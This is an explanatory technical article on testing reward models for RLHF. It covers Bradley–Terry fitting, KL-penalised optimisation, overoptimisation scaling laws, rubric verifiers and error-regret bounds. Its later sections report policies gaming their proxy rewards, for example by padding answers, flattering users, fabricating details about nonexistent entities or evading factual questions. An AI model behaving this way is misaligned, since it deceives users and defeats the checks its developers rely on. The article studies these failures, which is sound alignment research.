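# Evaluating reward models on the outputs of optimised policies, and separating spurious features from the true objective

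## What is a reward model, and how is it usually tested?

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number as the response's score. Developers of language models use these scores in place of human judges because people cannot grade every response that a model generates during training. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful or truthful answer either, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and train the language model to produce responses with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: training a language model that can follow a user's questions, collecting preference data and fitting a reward model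 to it, and optimising the language model against the scores.

In reinforcement learning, the language model is called a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The true reward, R, measures how well a response meets what people actually want, and the true return, J, is the average of R over a policy's responses. The reward model's score is a proxy for R. Experimenters cannot observe R directly, so they approximate it with human labels, checkable answers or a stronger model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the score as a lossy compression. It combines truthfulness, tone and safety into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may receive the same score.

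Testing a reward model is harder than it looks, because training a policy against it changes the responses that it has to score.

### Labelled pairs and the Bradley–Terry formula

Human judgements usually come as comparisons. A labeller reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one, which is labelled "chosen", while the other is labelled "rejected". Lambert points out that telling a good answer from a bad one is easier than writing a good one. Some interfaces also ask how much better the preferred response is, on a five- or eight-step scale, but developers mostly reduce this to a binary choice before they fit the reward model. In mathematics they don't need a labeller, since a correct answer can serve as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. Elsewhere, "chosen" means only that the labeller judged the response better than the other one, and both may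 be wrong.

The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, connects these choices to scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))].

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, exp(−1) is 0.368, and the probability that A is preferred is 1/(1 + 0.368), or 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability. A difference of 3 gives 0.95, and equal scores give 0.5.

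Developers usually build the reward model by adding a small layer to an existing language model. This layer turns the model's internal state at the end of the response into one number. They then adjust the parameters to minimise the average of −log P(chosen over rejected) across the labelled pairs. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B, so pairs scored in the wrong order have the most influence on how the parameters change.

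This loss depends only on the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so a score of 7 means nothing without another response's score to compare it with. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the scores can be shifted by any amount that depends only on the prompt without changing the preference probabilities or the policy that best solves the training problem described next.

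### Training a policy against the score

Training starts from a reference policy, typically the language model after it has learned to follow instructions. For prompts x from a fixed collection and responses y from the policy π, the standard objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the expected proxy reward. The second contains the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average, over responses from π, of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π moves away from π_ref, and the coefficient β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers and keeps it near the responses on which the reward model is accurate. Without a strong enough penalty or other constraint,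 training can keep raising the proxy reward after the true reward has begun to fall, which is called overoptimisation.

The objective has an exact solution:

π_new(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. So the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(score/β). To show that this policy is optimal, we can write the objective as a single average, the mean of r − β log(π/π_ref) over responses from π. Rearranging the formula for π_new gives r = β log(π_new/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this for r turns the objective for each prompt into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_new). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π_new, so π_new maximises the objective.

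Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The reference policy gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the reward model scores them 1 and 2. With β = 1, the weights are 0.8 × e¹ = 2.17 and 0.2 × e² = 1.48, so the new probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40. The expected score rises from 1.2 to 1.4, with a penalty of 0.11. Always answering B would raise the expected score to 2, but the penalty would be 1.61. A smaller β weakens the penalty, so B's probability rises to 0.65 at β = 0.5 and to 0.9998 at β = 0.1.

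The size of the scores therefore matters as well as their order. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. Two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically and still lead to different policies.

A real prompt has too many possible responses for anyone to compute Z(x), so developers use methods that approximate the exact solution or avoid the need for it.

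Best-of-N sampling draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward model score, without changing the policy's parameters. The policy and the selection rule together act as a new policy, and one can measure its KL divergence from the reference policy as with any other policy.

Policy-gradient methods change the policy's parameters. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes responses that beat a baseline more likely and the rest less likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) takes its baseline from an additional network that predicts the reward still to come. It also clips the updates, so it stops pushing the probability of a word or word fragment once that probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the desired direction. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not need the additional network. It draws several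 responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The KL penalty is standard in RLHF, but Lambert reports that many developers switch it off when they use automatically checkable rewards to train models to reason.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues substituted the rearranged solution, which expresses the score through the policy, into the Bradley–Terry formula. The incomputable Z(x) cancels because both responses in a pair share the same prompt. The resulting loss on labelled pairs depends only on the policy and the reference policy. The trained policy then contains an implicit reward model, with score β log(π/π_ref), and one can test it on pairs like any other reward model.

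### Pairwise accuracy

A reward model is usually tested on data in the same format as its training data, a set of prompts that each have a chosen and a rejected response. The model scores both responses, and the pair counts as correct if the chosen one scores higher. The share of correct pairs is called the pairwise accuracy. *RewardBench* (2024), the first benchmark built for reward models, uses this measure, and random guessing gives 50%. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025), offers four responses to most prompts, only one of them correct, so guessing gives 25%. Its final score is an unweighted average over six domains.

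Accuracy depends only on which response in a pair scores higher, not on the size of the gap. A pair whose scores differ by 0.01 counts as much as one whose scores differ by 10, although in the exact solution a gap between two scores multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by exp(gap/β). *RewardBench 2* partly addresses this with a subset called Ties, where a prompt has several correct answers. The result on this subset depends partly on whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones.

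The choice of test pairs also strongly affects a reward model's score. One reward model built on Mistral 7B, an open language model, scored 97.8% in the Chat section of *RewardBench* but 50.7% in the section labelled Hard, about the level of random guessing. Its overall score of 76.9 does not show this difference, and how good the model is depends on which kind of comparison it will meet in training.

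### Where the responses come from

A reward model is trained, tested and used on different sets of responses. Developers train it on preference data, which are labelled pairs of responses. In the textbook procedure, the reference policy generates these responses, but many developers reuse public datasets that pool responses from other models. According to Lambert, pairs from the policy being trained or a closely related model work better, because different models write in different ways.

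The audit distribution is the fixed set of prompts and responses used to test the reward model, such as RewardBench. Testers could draw it from the reference policy, but Lamparth and colleagues observe that benchmarks are not normally built this way.

The policy-induced distribution is the distribution of prompts and a given policy's responses to them. Each training update changes the policy and therefore this distribution, while the audit distribution stays fixed. The true return J is an average over the policy-induced distribution, which is also the distribution that users of the finished model encounter.

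### Features that a reward model may favour

These differences matter more because reward models can learn to favour not only quality but also other properties that tend to accompany it in preference data. Researchers call such a property a spurious feature if, roughly, the true reward does not depend on it once other listed features are fixed.

Length is the best-known candidate for a spurious feature. Human labellers pick the longer of two responses slightly more often than not, and a reward model can learn this preference. Lamparth and colleagues cite an estimate in which a language model labelled pairs of responses by a rule that favours length. Its labels matched 57.1% of the human votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare the answers of two models.

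Sycophancy means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of the truth. Research in the same review found that whether a response matches the user's stated beliefs is one of the better predictors of human preference. The third feature that recurs in this literature is expressed confidence. Raters tend to mark down answers that admit uncertainty, whether or not the uncertainty is warranted.

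*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found all three biases in current reward models. It examined five, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 ranking. To test for length bias, it used school mathematics problems, each with a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. An older reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, did no better than chance with the ordinary answers but picked the padded correct answers at a high rate. Several newer models had the opposite bias and preferred short wrong answers to long correct ones, probably because their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length.

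To test the effect of expressed confidence, Fein and colleagues prefixed answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer carried this prefix. When both answers were wrong, all five reward models favoured the unhedged one, though a user would want the opposite.

These experiments, too, used responses the researchers had prepared in advance. They show which responses a reward model scores higher on an audit distribution, and the exact solution above shows how much a policy can amplify such a preference. Suppose that one response in a thousand from the reference policy is long, flattering and confident in tone, that the reward model scores such responses 3 points above all others without good reason, and that β is 0.3. The solution multiplies their odds by exp(10), about 22,000, and their share of the policy's output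 rises from 0.1% to 96%. In a test set drawn from the reference policy, the same mistake would affect so few pairs that it would barely lower the accuracy. This raises the question of how well a reward model's accuracy on the audit distribution predicts its accuracy on the responses of a policy trained to maximise its reward.

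## How does optimisation change the responses a reward model must judge?

Optimising a policy against a reward model makes it give responses that the reference policy rarely gave. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) sampled answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and used a small reward model to pick the best. Out of 10 answers it picked "A sponge", but out of 100 it picked one about a tornado full of sharp debris, an answer so unusual that it took many samples to find. The small model scored the tornado at 0.90 and the sponge at 0.23, while a much larger reward model, used as the ground truth, scored them at −0.34 and 0.48. Results on a single riddle vary erratically (out of 30,000 samples the small model picked a pothole, which the larger model scored highly), but averages over many prompts follow a regular pattern.

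### How far best-of-N moves a policy

Researchers usually measure the movement away from the reference policy by the KL divergence. For best-of-N they can calculate it from N alone:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The derivation replaces each response's score with its percentile u among the reference policy's responses, a number between 0 and 1. If no two responses tie, the percentiles of ordinary samples are uniform, with density 1, and the largest of N samples has density N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the second density divided by the first, taken over the distribution of the largest sample, which gives log N + (N − 1)·E[log u]. Under that distribution, E[log u] is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.40 for N = 10, 5.91 for N = 1,000 and 10.0 for N = 60,000.

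Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the expression is only an upper bound on the divergence, because a language model can produce the same response twice. Gao and colleagues, like many others, had treated it as exact. In the paper's example, a model gives one of two responses with equal probability. Best-of-N can at most make the better one certain, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large N is. The bound is nearly exact when every response is improbable. If none has a probability above δ, the expression overstates the divergence by at most 2N(N − 1)δ, which is 0.002 for N = 1,000 and δ of one in a billion. This condition usually holds for long answers but may fail for one-word answers.

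Gao and colleagues plotted their results against d, the square root of the KL divergence. The exact solution from the previous section shows why this is a natural scale. Suppose the scores of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Multiplying each response's probability by exp(score/β) raises the average score by σ²/β and gives a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²). Eliminating β gives a gain of σ√(2·KL), so the proxy reward grows in proportion to d. In their experiments, the proxy reward grew roughly linearly with d, but the true reward did not.

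### The gold reward model experiments

Researchers had often seen overoptimisation before 2022, but human labels cost too much for anyone to measure it carefully. Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They took 100,000 pairs of responses from a policy and marked the response in each pair with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-N and by PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score. The starting policy's average score was set to zero.

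The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score:

- best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method, and this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first and β sets how soon it starts to fall. The researchers tried several formulas and kept those that fitted best, rather than deriving them from theory. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. But they chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

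For best-of-N, the curve's slope is α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β) with height α²/(4β). The gold score returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) with height β·exp(α/β − 1). The gold score returns to its starting level at e (about 2.72) times the peak distance.

With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score for best-of-N peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4, or about 148 samples. At 22,000 samples, the divergence is 9 and the gold score has dropped to 0.75. For reinforcement learning, with invented constants of α = 0.6 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1.01 when d = exp(1.4) = 4.06. The divergence at that peak is 16.4, about four times the best-of-N figure, and the gold score falls back to zero at a divergence of about 121.

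Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the policy and to make it worse. Best-of-N searches close to the reference policy, whereas each reinforcement learning step starts from the policy that the last step produced, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A policy can also change in ways that add to the divergence without affecting the proxy score or the gold score. Policies produced by different methods may therefore have been optimised to different degrees even at the same KL divergence. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of against KL divergence.

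The KL penalty made the policy stop earlier along the same curve of gold score against divergence. At any given divergence, the gold score was no higher than without the penalty, and the proxy score was more inflated. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

### Why the true reward falls

Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for a high gold score and partly for high noise, in proportion to their variances. When the variances are equal, half of the gain in the proxy score is a gain in the gold score. The gold score therefore rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls.

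The gold score can fall only if the proxy becomes less reliable as the responses change. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may learn that longer is better without limit, and optimisation then produces answers so long that the rule no longer holds. They attribute the β term mostly to such failures outside the training distribution, but this is their interpretation of the curves, as they did not trace the fall in gold score to particular features.

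*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a small model to show that the effect of optimisation depends on which outputs a proxy misjudges, as well as on the size of its errors. The model has only a handful of possible outputs, so the effect can be calculated exactly. One proxy overrates bad outputs that are initially rare, and another overrates an output that is already common. Both proxies have a largest error of 0.9. As optimisation gets stronger, the true reward under the first proxy rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40, while under the second it falls from the start. Only the second proxy's error would appear often in a test set drawn from the reference policy.

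### Larger proxies and more data

Larger proxies were more robust to optimisation in the 2022 experiments. For best-of-N, both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, α could be held constant across proxy sizes, while β shrank as the proxies grew. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it was better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

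More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Repeating the same data worked less well than adding new comparisons. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.684, compared with 0.655 for one pass over 8,000 (guessing gives 0.693). Once there was enough data, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect.

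Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since proposed a law relating the peak gold score to the number of comparisons, M. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied M from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy they tried values of N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold score. This peak followed a straight line in √(log M). For the smallest proxy, that line explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 99.0% for a line in log M and only 57% for a line in M, so the data hardly distinguish the first two. Either way, returns diminish quickly, since √(log M) grows by only 40% over the 500-fold range of M they tested.

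They also proved a ceiling on the gain, assuming that gold scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no policy can gain more than

σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from K is the line σ√(2·KL) derived above. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the comparisons contain no information about any others. The best a policy can do is to find the top response among those 2pM, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows like the square root of the logarithm of their number. It follows that the KL budget should grow with log M. With a larger budget the ceiling stays where it is and the policy risks overoptimisation.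 Real gold scores were somewhat skewed in the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues inspected, and they selected or reweighted sampled responses instead of training a policy, so the rule still needs a test under reinforcement learning.

Developers can also collect new labels during training and refit the reward model to the policy's latest responses. If they do this k times and the policy covers a distance of d/k in each round, adding up the gains from the reinforcement learning formula gives

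R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k),

an improvement of βd log k over a single round. Gao and colleagues derived this on the assumption that α and β stay the same in every round, but did not test it. The experiments in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) are less encouraging for proxies that learn only from numerical scores. Each update brought the proxy back into line with the expert model that supplied the scores, yet the policy overoptimised the updated proxy within 200 training steps every time. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback was much more robust.

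### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it still overoptimises. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same preference pairs. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven KL coefficients. GPT-4 then compared the summaries with those in the dataset.

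With all three methods, the model's win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Runs with a weak KL constraint performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest models overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest hardly overoptimised under IPO. The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-N curve. Among models of the same size, the implicit reward model's accuracy on labelled pairs had little or no relation to the win rate.

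The likely cause is that the DPO loss constrains only the responses that appear in the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, all equally likely under the reference policy. One labeller preferred the first to the second, another had the opposite preference, and nobody rated the third. The loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the first two, so a policy that gives each of them 50% has the same loss as one that gives each of them 1% and the unrated response 98%. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data.

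### Equal test accuracy, different policies

Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same validation loss would withstand optimisation equally well, and found weak evidence for this. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found strong evidence in *Helping or Herding?* that similar test accuracy does not guarantee similar behaviour under optimisation. They pretrained five copies of T5, a language model, changing only the random seed, which determined each copy's initial parameters and sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size.

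The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out pairs. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose differently more than half the time. Each reward model also gave its own choices higher scores than the others did, and the gap was widest for reward models with a different pretraining seed. During reinforcement learning, their rankings of the policy's responses diverged further, especially when the KL penalty was weak. The preference data had determined how the reward models scored only those responses that resembled the ones in the data.

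One remedy is to combine several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. The Bradley–Terry loss does not fix the level of a model's scores, so Eisenstein and colleagues made the models comparable by adding a term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. In best-of-N, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the reference policy's 85.3% of the time on average. Averaging the scores of five models raised this to 87.3% when they shared a pretraining seed and to 90% when their pretraining seeds differed. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues saw more overoptimisation under reinforcement learning when they used a general language model as the judge instead.

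Ensembles of reward models did not help where all members made the same mistake. After training for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the chosen and rejected answers in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, leaving fewer opportunities for error. Such responses are so far from the training data that the reward models all extrapolate in the same direction, and their agreement looks like certainty. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this mathematically. As an ensemble grows, the policy converges to the optimal policy for the average reward model, so independent errors cancel but a shared bias remains.

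In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies from three model families against two proxies matched for accuracy, and the resulting policies behaved very differently. Neither proxy checked facts, but one rewarded confident, specific claims and the other rewarded signs of diligence. Policies trained against the first made up details about nonexistent entities in 97% to 100% of test questions. Policies trained against the second avoided answering factual questions in 67% to 98% of cases. Overall, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no basis in quality, and the gold score levelled off.

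### Rubrics

Recent training methods often replace the single score with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each prompt. A language model called the verifier marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether this prevents overoptimisation. They trained the open language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models from different companies marked the responses against the same rubrics. Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical and 76% of science criteria, and the strong one on 92% of both.

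Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the weighted share of criteria newly marked as met by the verifier that all three panel models rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The high starting values partly reflect the verifier's ordinary mistakes, so the increase is better evidence of exploitation than the level. Medical policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar increase. With the strong verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both verifiers made similar kinds of errors. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion or only covered a related topic, and they inferred claims that the answers never made.

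The weak verifier's own scores did not reveal the problem, because they peaked at or just before the end of training. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong verifier was still improving. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a similar check, in which the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade the policy every 20 training steps, on prompts unlike those used in training. The paper treats a large gap between their scores as a sign that the policy is overfitting to the training judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reproduce this behaviour reliably by planting known biases in the judge.

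A better verifier cannot correct an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel of three models to compare medical answers from the original model with those from the policy trained with the strong verifier. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% went to checking correctness or to things an answer should avoid. The researchers trained each configuration only once and did not change the rubrics to test whether this imbalance caused the decline. The strong verifier's 92% agreement with the panel could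 not have revealed the problem, because both applied the same rubrics in that test.

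## Can a reward model with high test accuracy still produce a bad policy?

Yes, as the example below shows. It has one prompt and four possible responses. The reward model scores A, B and C exactly right but badly overrates D, the worst response, which the reference policy gives one time in a thousand.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Proxy score | Probability after optimisation (β = 0.5) |
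|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.022 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 |
| C | 0.199 | −1 | −1 | 0.0002 |
| D | 0.001 | −2 | 6 | 0.976 |

Suppose testers draw pairs of different responses from the reference policy. The reward model orders a pair wrongly only if the pair includes D. That happens in 0.32% of pairs, so the pairwise accuracy is 99.7%. The reward model would make about three mistakes on a test set of 1,000 pairs, and a larger test set would only give a more precise estimate of the same accuracy.

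In the exact solution with β = 0.5, the weight of D is 0.001 × e¹², or 163, while the other three weights add up to 4.0. The optimised policy therefore answers D 98% of the time, and the true return falls from 0.30 to −1.93. With β = 1 the true return falls only to 0.22, and with β = 2 it rises to 0.52. The reward model's test accuracy is 99.7% in all three cases.

### Error-regret mismatch

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term error-regret mismatch for a reward model that has low error on the data distribution but produces a policy with large regret. The paper measures error as the average of |r − R| over the data distribution, divided by the range of R, and regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible true return. For a given error ε and regret limit L, a data distribution is safe if every reward model with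 an error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L, and unsafe otherwise. In the example, the error is 0.001 × 8/3, or 0.0027, and the regret is 0.98.

Their first theorem is reassuring. If the data distribution gives every response some probability, then for any L there is an ε small enough to make the distribution safe. For a single prompt and no KL penalty, the proof is short. Let a be the truly best response and b the one that the reward model scores highest. Since r(b) is at least r(a), the loss R(a) − R(b) cannot exceed the error at a plus the error at b. A response with probability p contributes p times its error to the average. So if no response is rarer than p_min, those two errors add up to at most ε · range(R)/p_min, and the regret is at most ε/p_min. For tasks with many steps, Fluri and colleagues show that the distribution is safe if

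ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · range(J)/range(R) · p_min · L,

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. They also show that this condition is within a factor of √2 of the best possible.

This guarantee is weak when p_min is small. In the example p_min is 0.001, so the short proof limits regret to 2.7, which is useless because regret cannot exceed 1. For language models, p_min is far smaller. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked with a string of tokens (words or word fragments) to which the chat version of Llama 2 gives a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸². With a p_min that small, no reward model could be accurate enough for the theorem to apply.

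The second result fixes ε in advance. A data distribution is then unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and uses only responses whose total probability under the data is below ε. The proof is that raising the true reward on those responses until they score highest makes the bad policy optimal, while the responses are so rare that the average error stays within ε. In the example, scoring D only slightly above 1 would make an unpenalised policy always answer D, at an average error of 0.001.

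If there are at least 1/ε bad policies that have no responses in common, every data distribution is unsafe. The probabilities of their responses cannot add up to more than one, so the responses of at least one of these policies must have a total probability of at most ε in the data. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri argues that this case is plausible. A chatbot can answer a dangerous request in many styles, for example in different languages or with a cat emoji in place of every space. With ε = 0.01, a hundred such styles are enough. The reward model may have learned to penalise harmful answers in every common style and still give a high score to one in a rare style.

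These worst-case results prove that a bad reward model can fit the data within the permitted error, but they don't show how likely training is to find one. Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and leaves open how many of the failures seen in practice have this cause.

### Coverage

The mismatch depends on how well the data cover the responses that the optimised policy gives. If π is the policy and μ the data distribution, the gap between the proxy return and the true return is the average of r − R over π. Rewriting it as an average over μ gives each response the weight π/μ, so

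|proxy return − true return| ≤ max(π/μ) · (average of |r − R| over μ).

In the example, the largest ratio is 0.976/0.001 = 976 and the average error is 0.008, so the gap between proxy and true return can be at most 7.8. The actual gap reaches this limit (a proxy return of 5.88 against a true return of −1.93) because all of the error falls on the response whose probability grew most.

Several recent papers build on this inequality. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that the worst true return compatible with a given average error equals the proxy return minus the error times a coverage coefficient of this type. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) replaces the largest ratio with a coefficient based on the χ² divergence, which is the average of π/μ over the policy's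 own responses, minus 1. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) derives a distribution of responses to label that keeps the coverage term small, because bounded rewards limit the error term but not the coverage term.

### What a KL penalty changes

A KL penalty discourages large ratios, so it might prevent the mismatch, and Fluri and colleagues proved one result that supports this. If the reference policy is not already optimal under the true reward and the penalty, a sufficiently small error in the reward model guarantees that the optimised policy has a higher true return than the reference policy. This is because, as the error shrinks, the optimised policy approaches the one that is optimal for the true reward under the same penalty. That policy must have a higher true return than the reference policy, because the reference policy has the smallest possible penalty and still scores lower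 on true return minus the penalty.

The problem remains for a fixed error. The exact solution gives the score a bad response needs to make up half of the policy's output. At β = 0.5, D reaches half when its weight is 4.0, the total weight of the other responses. This requires a score of 4.15 and gives an average error of 0.006. If D had a probability of one in a billion, it would need a score of 11.1, and the average error would be only 0.000000013. In general, a response with probability p needs a score of roughly β · log(1/p), which adds about p · β · log(1/p) to the average error. As p shrinks, the required score grows slowly and the added error approaches zero.

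Fluri and colleagues prove a version of this for RLHF, where error is measured on labellers' choices between pairs of responses. If every prompt has at least one bad response that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give, preference data drawn from that policy are unsafe. Large language models probably meet this condition, since they put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of the possible responses.

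### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues asked how large the errors on rare responses can be before a KL penalty loses all effect. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx). Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal distributions are light-tailed.

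Their central theorem states that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy return at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of scores above t to c/t, for some constant c. The mean rises by at least about c, since a probability of c/t now sits on scores above t. The divergence is roughly

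(c/t) · log[(c/t)/P(U > t)].

For a heavy tail, log[1/P(U > t)] grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases. With a gain of c = 10 and a threshold of t = 1,000,000, the divergence is 0.0003 if P(U > t) is t⁻³. If the tail is exponential, with P(U > t) = e^(−t), the same gain requires a divergence of about 10, and raising the threshold would not reduce it.

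If the true reward is light-tailed, its average cannot move far when the divergence is close to zero. The policy then has an enormous proxy return but no more true reward than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that under a fixed penalty the proxy return and the divergence would more likely grow together.

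The result fails if the reward is bounded or light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also proved that, for light tails, if V and X are independent and V has no upper limit, the true return of the optimised policy grows without limit as β goes to zero.

The error must be independent of the true quality V here, and this condition is easy to break. In their counterexample, V follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. It averages zero at every value of V, so the proxy is unbiased. But almost every response with a very high proxy reward gets it from a large error, which only mediocre responses can have, so the average V among these responses tends to zero as the proxy reward rises. The four-response example, which has bounded scores, also fails because its error depends on quality, falling entirely on the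 worst response.

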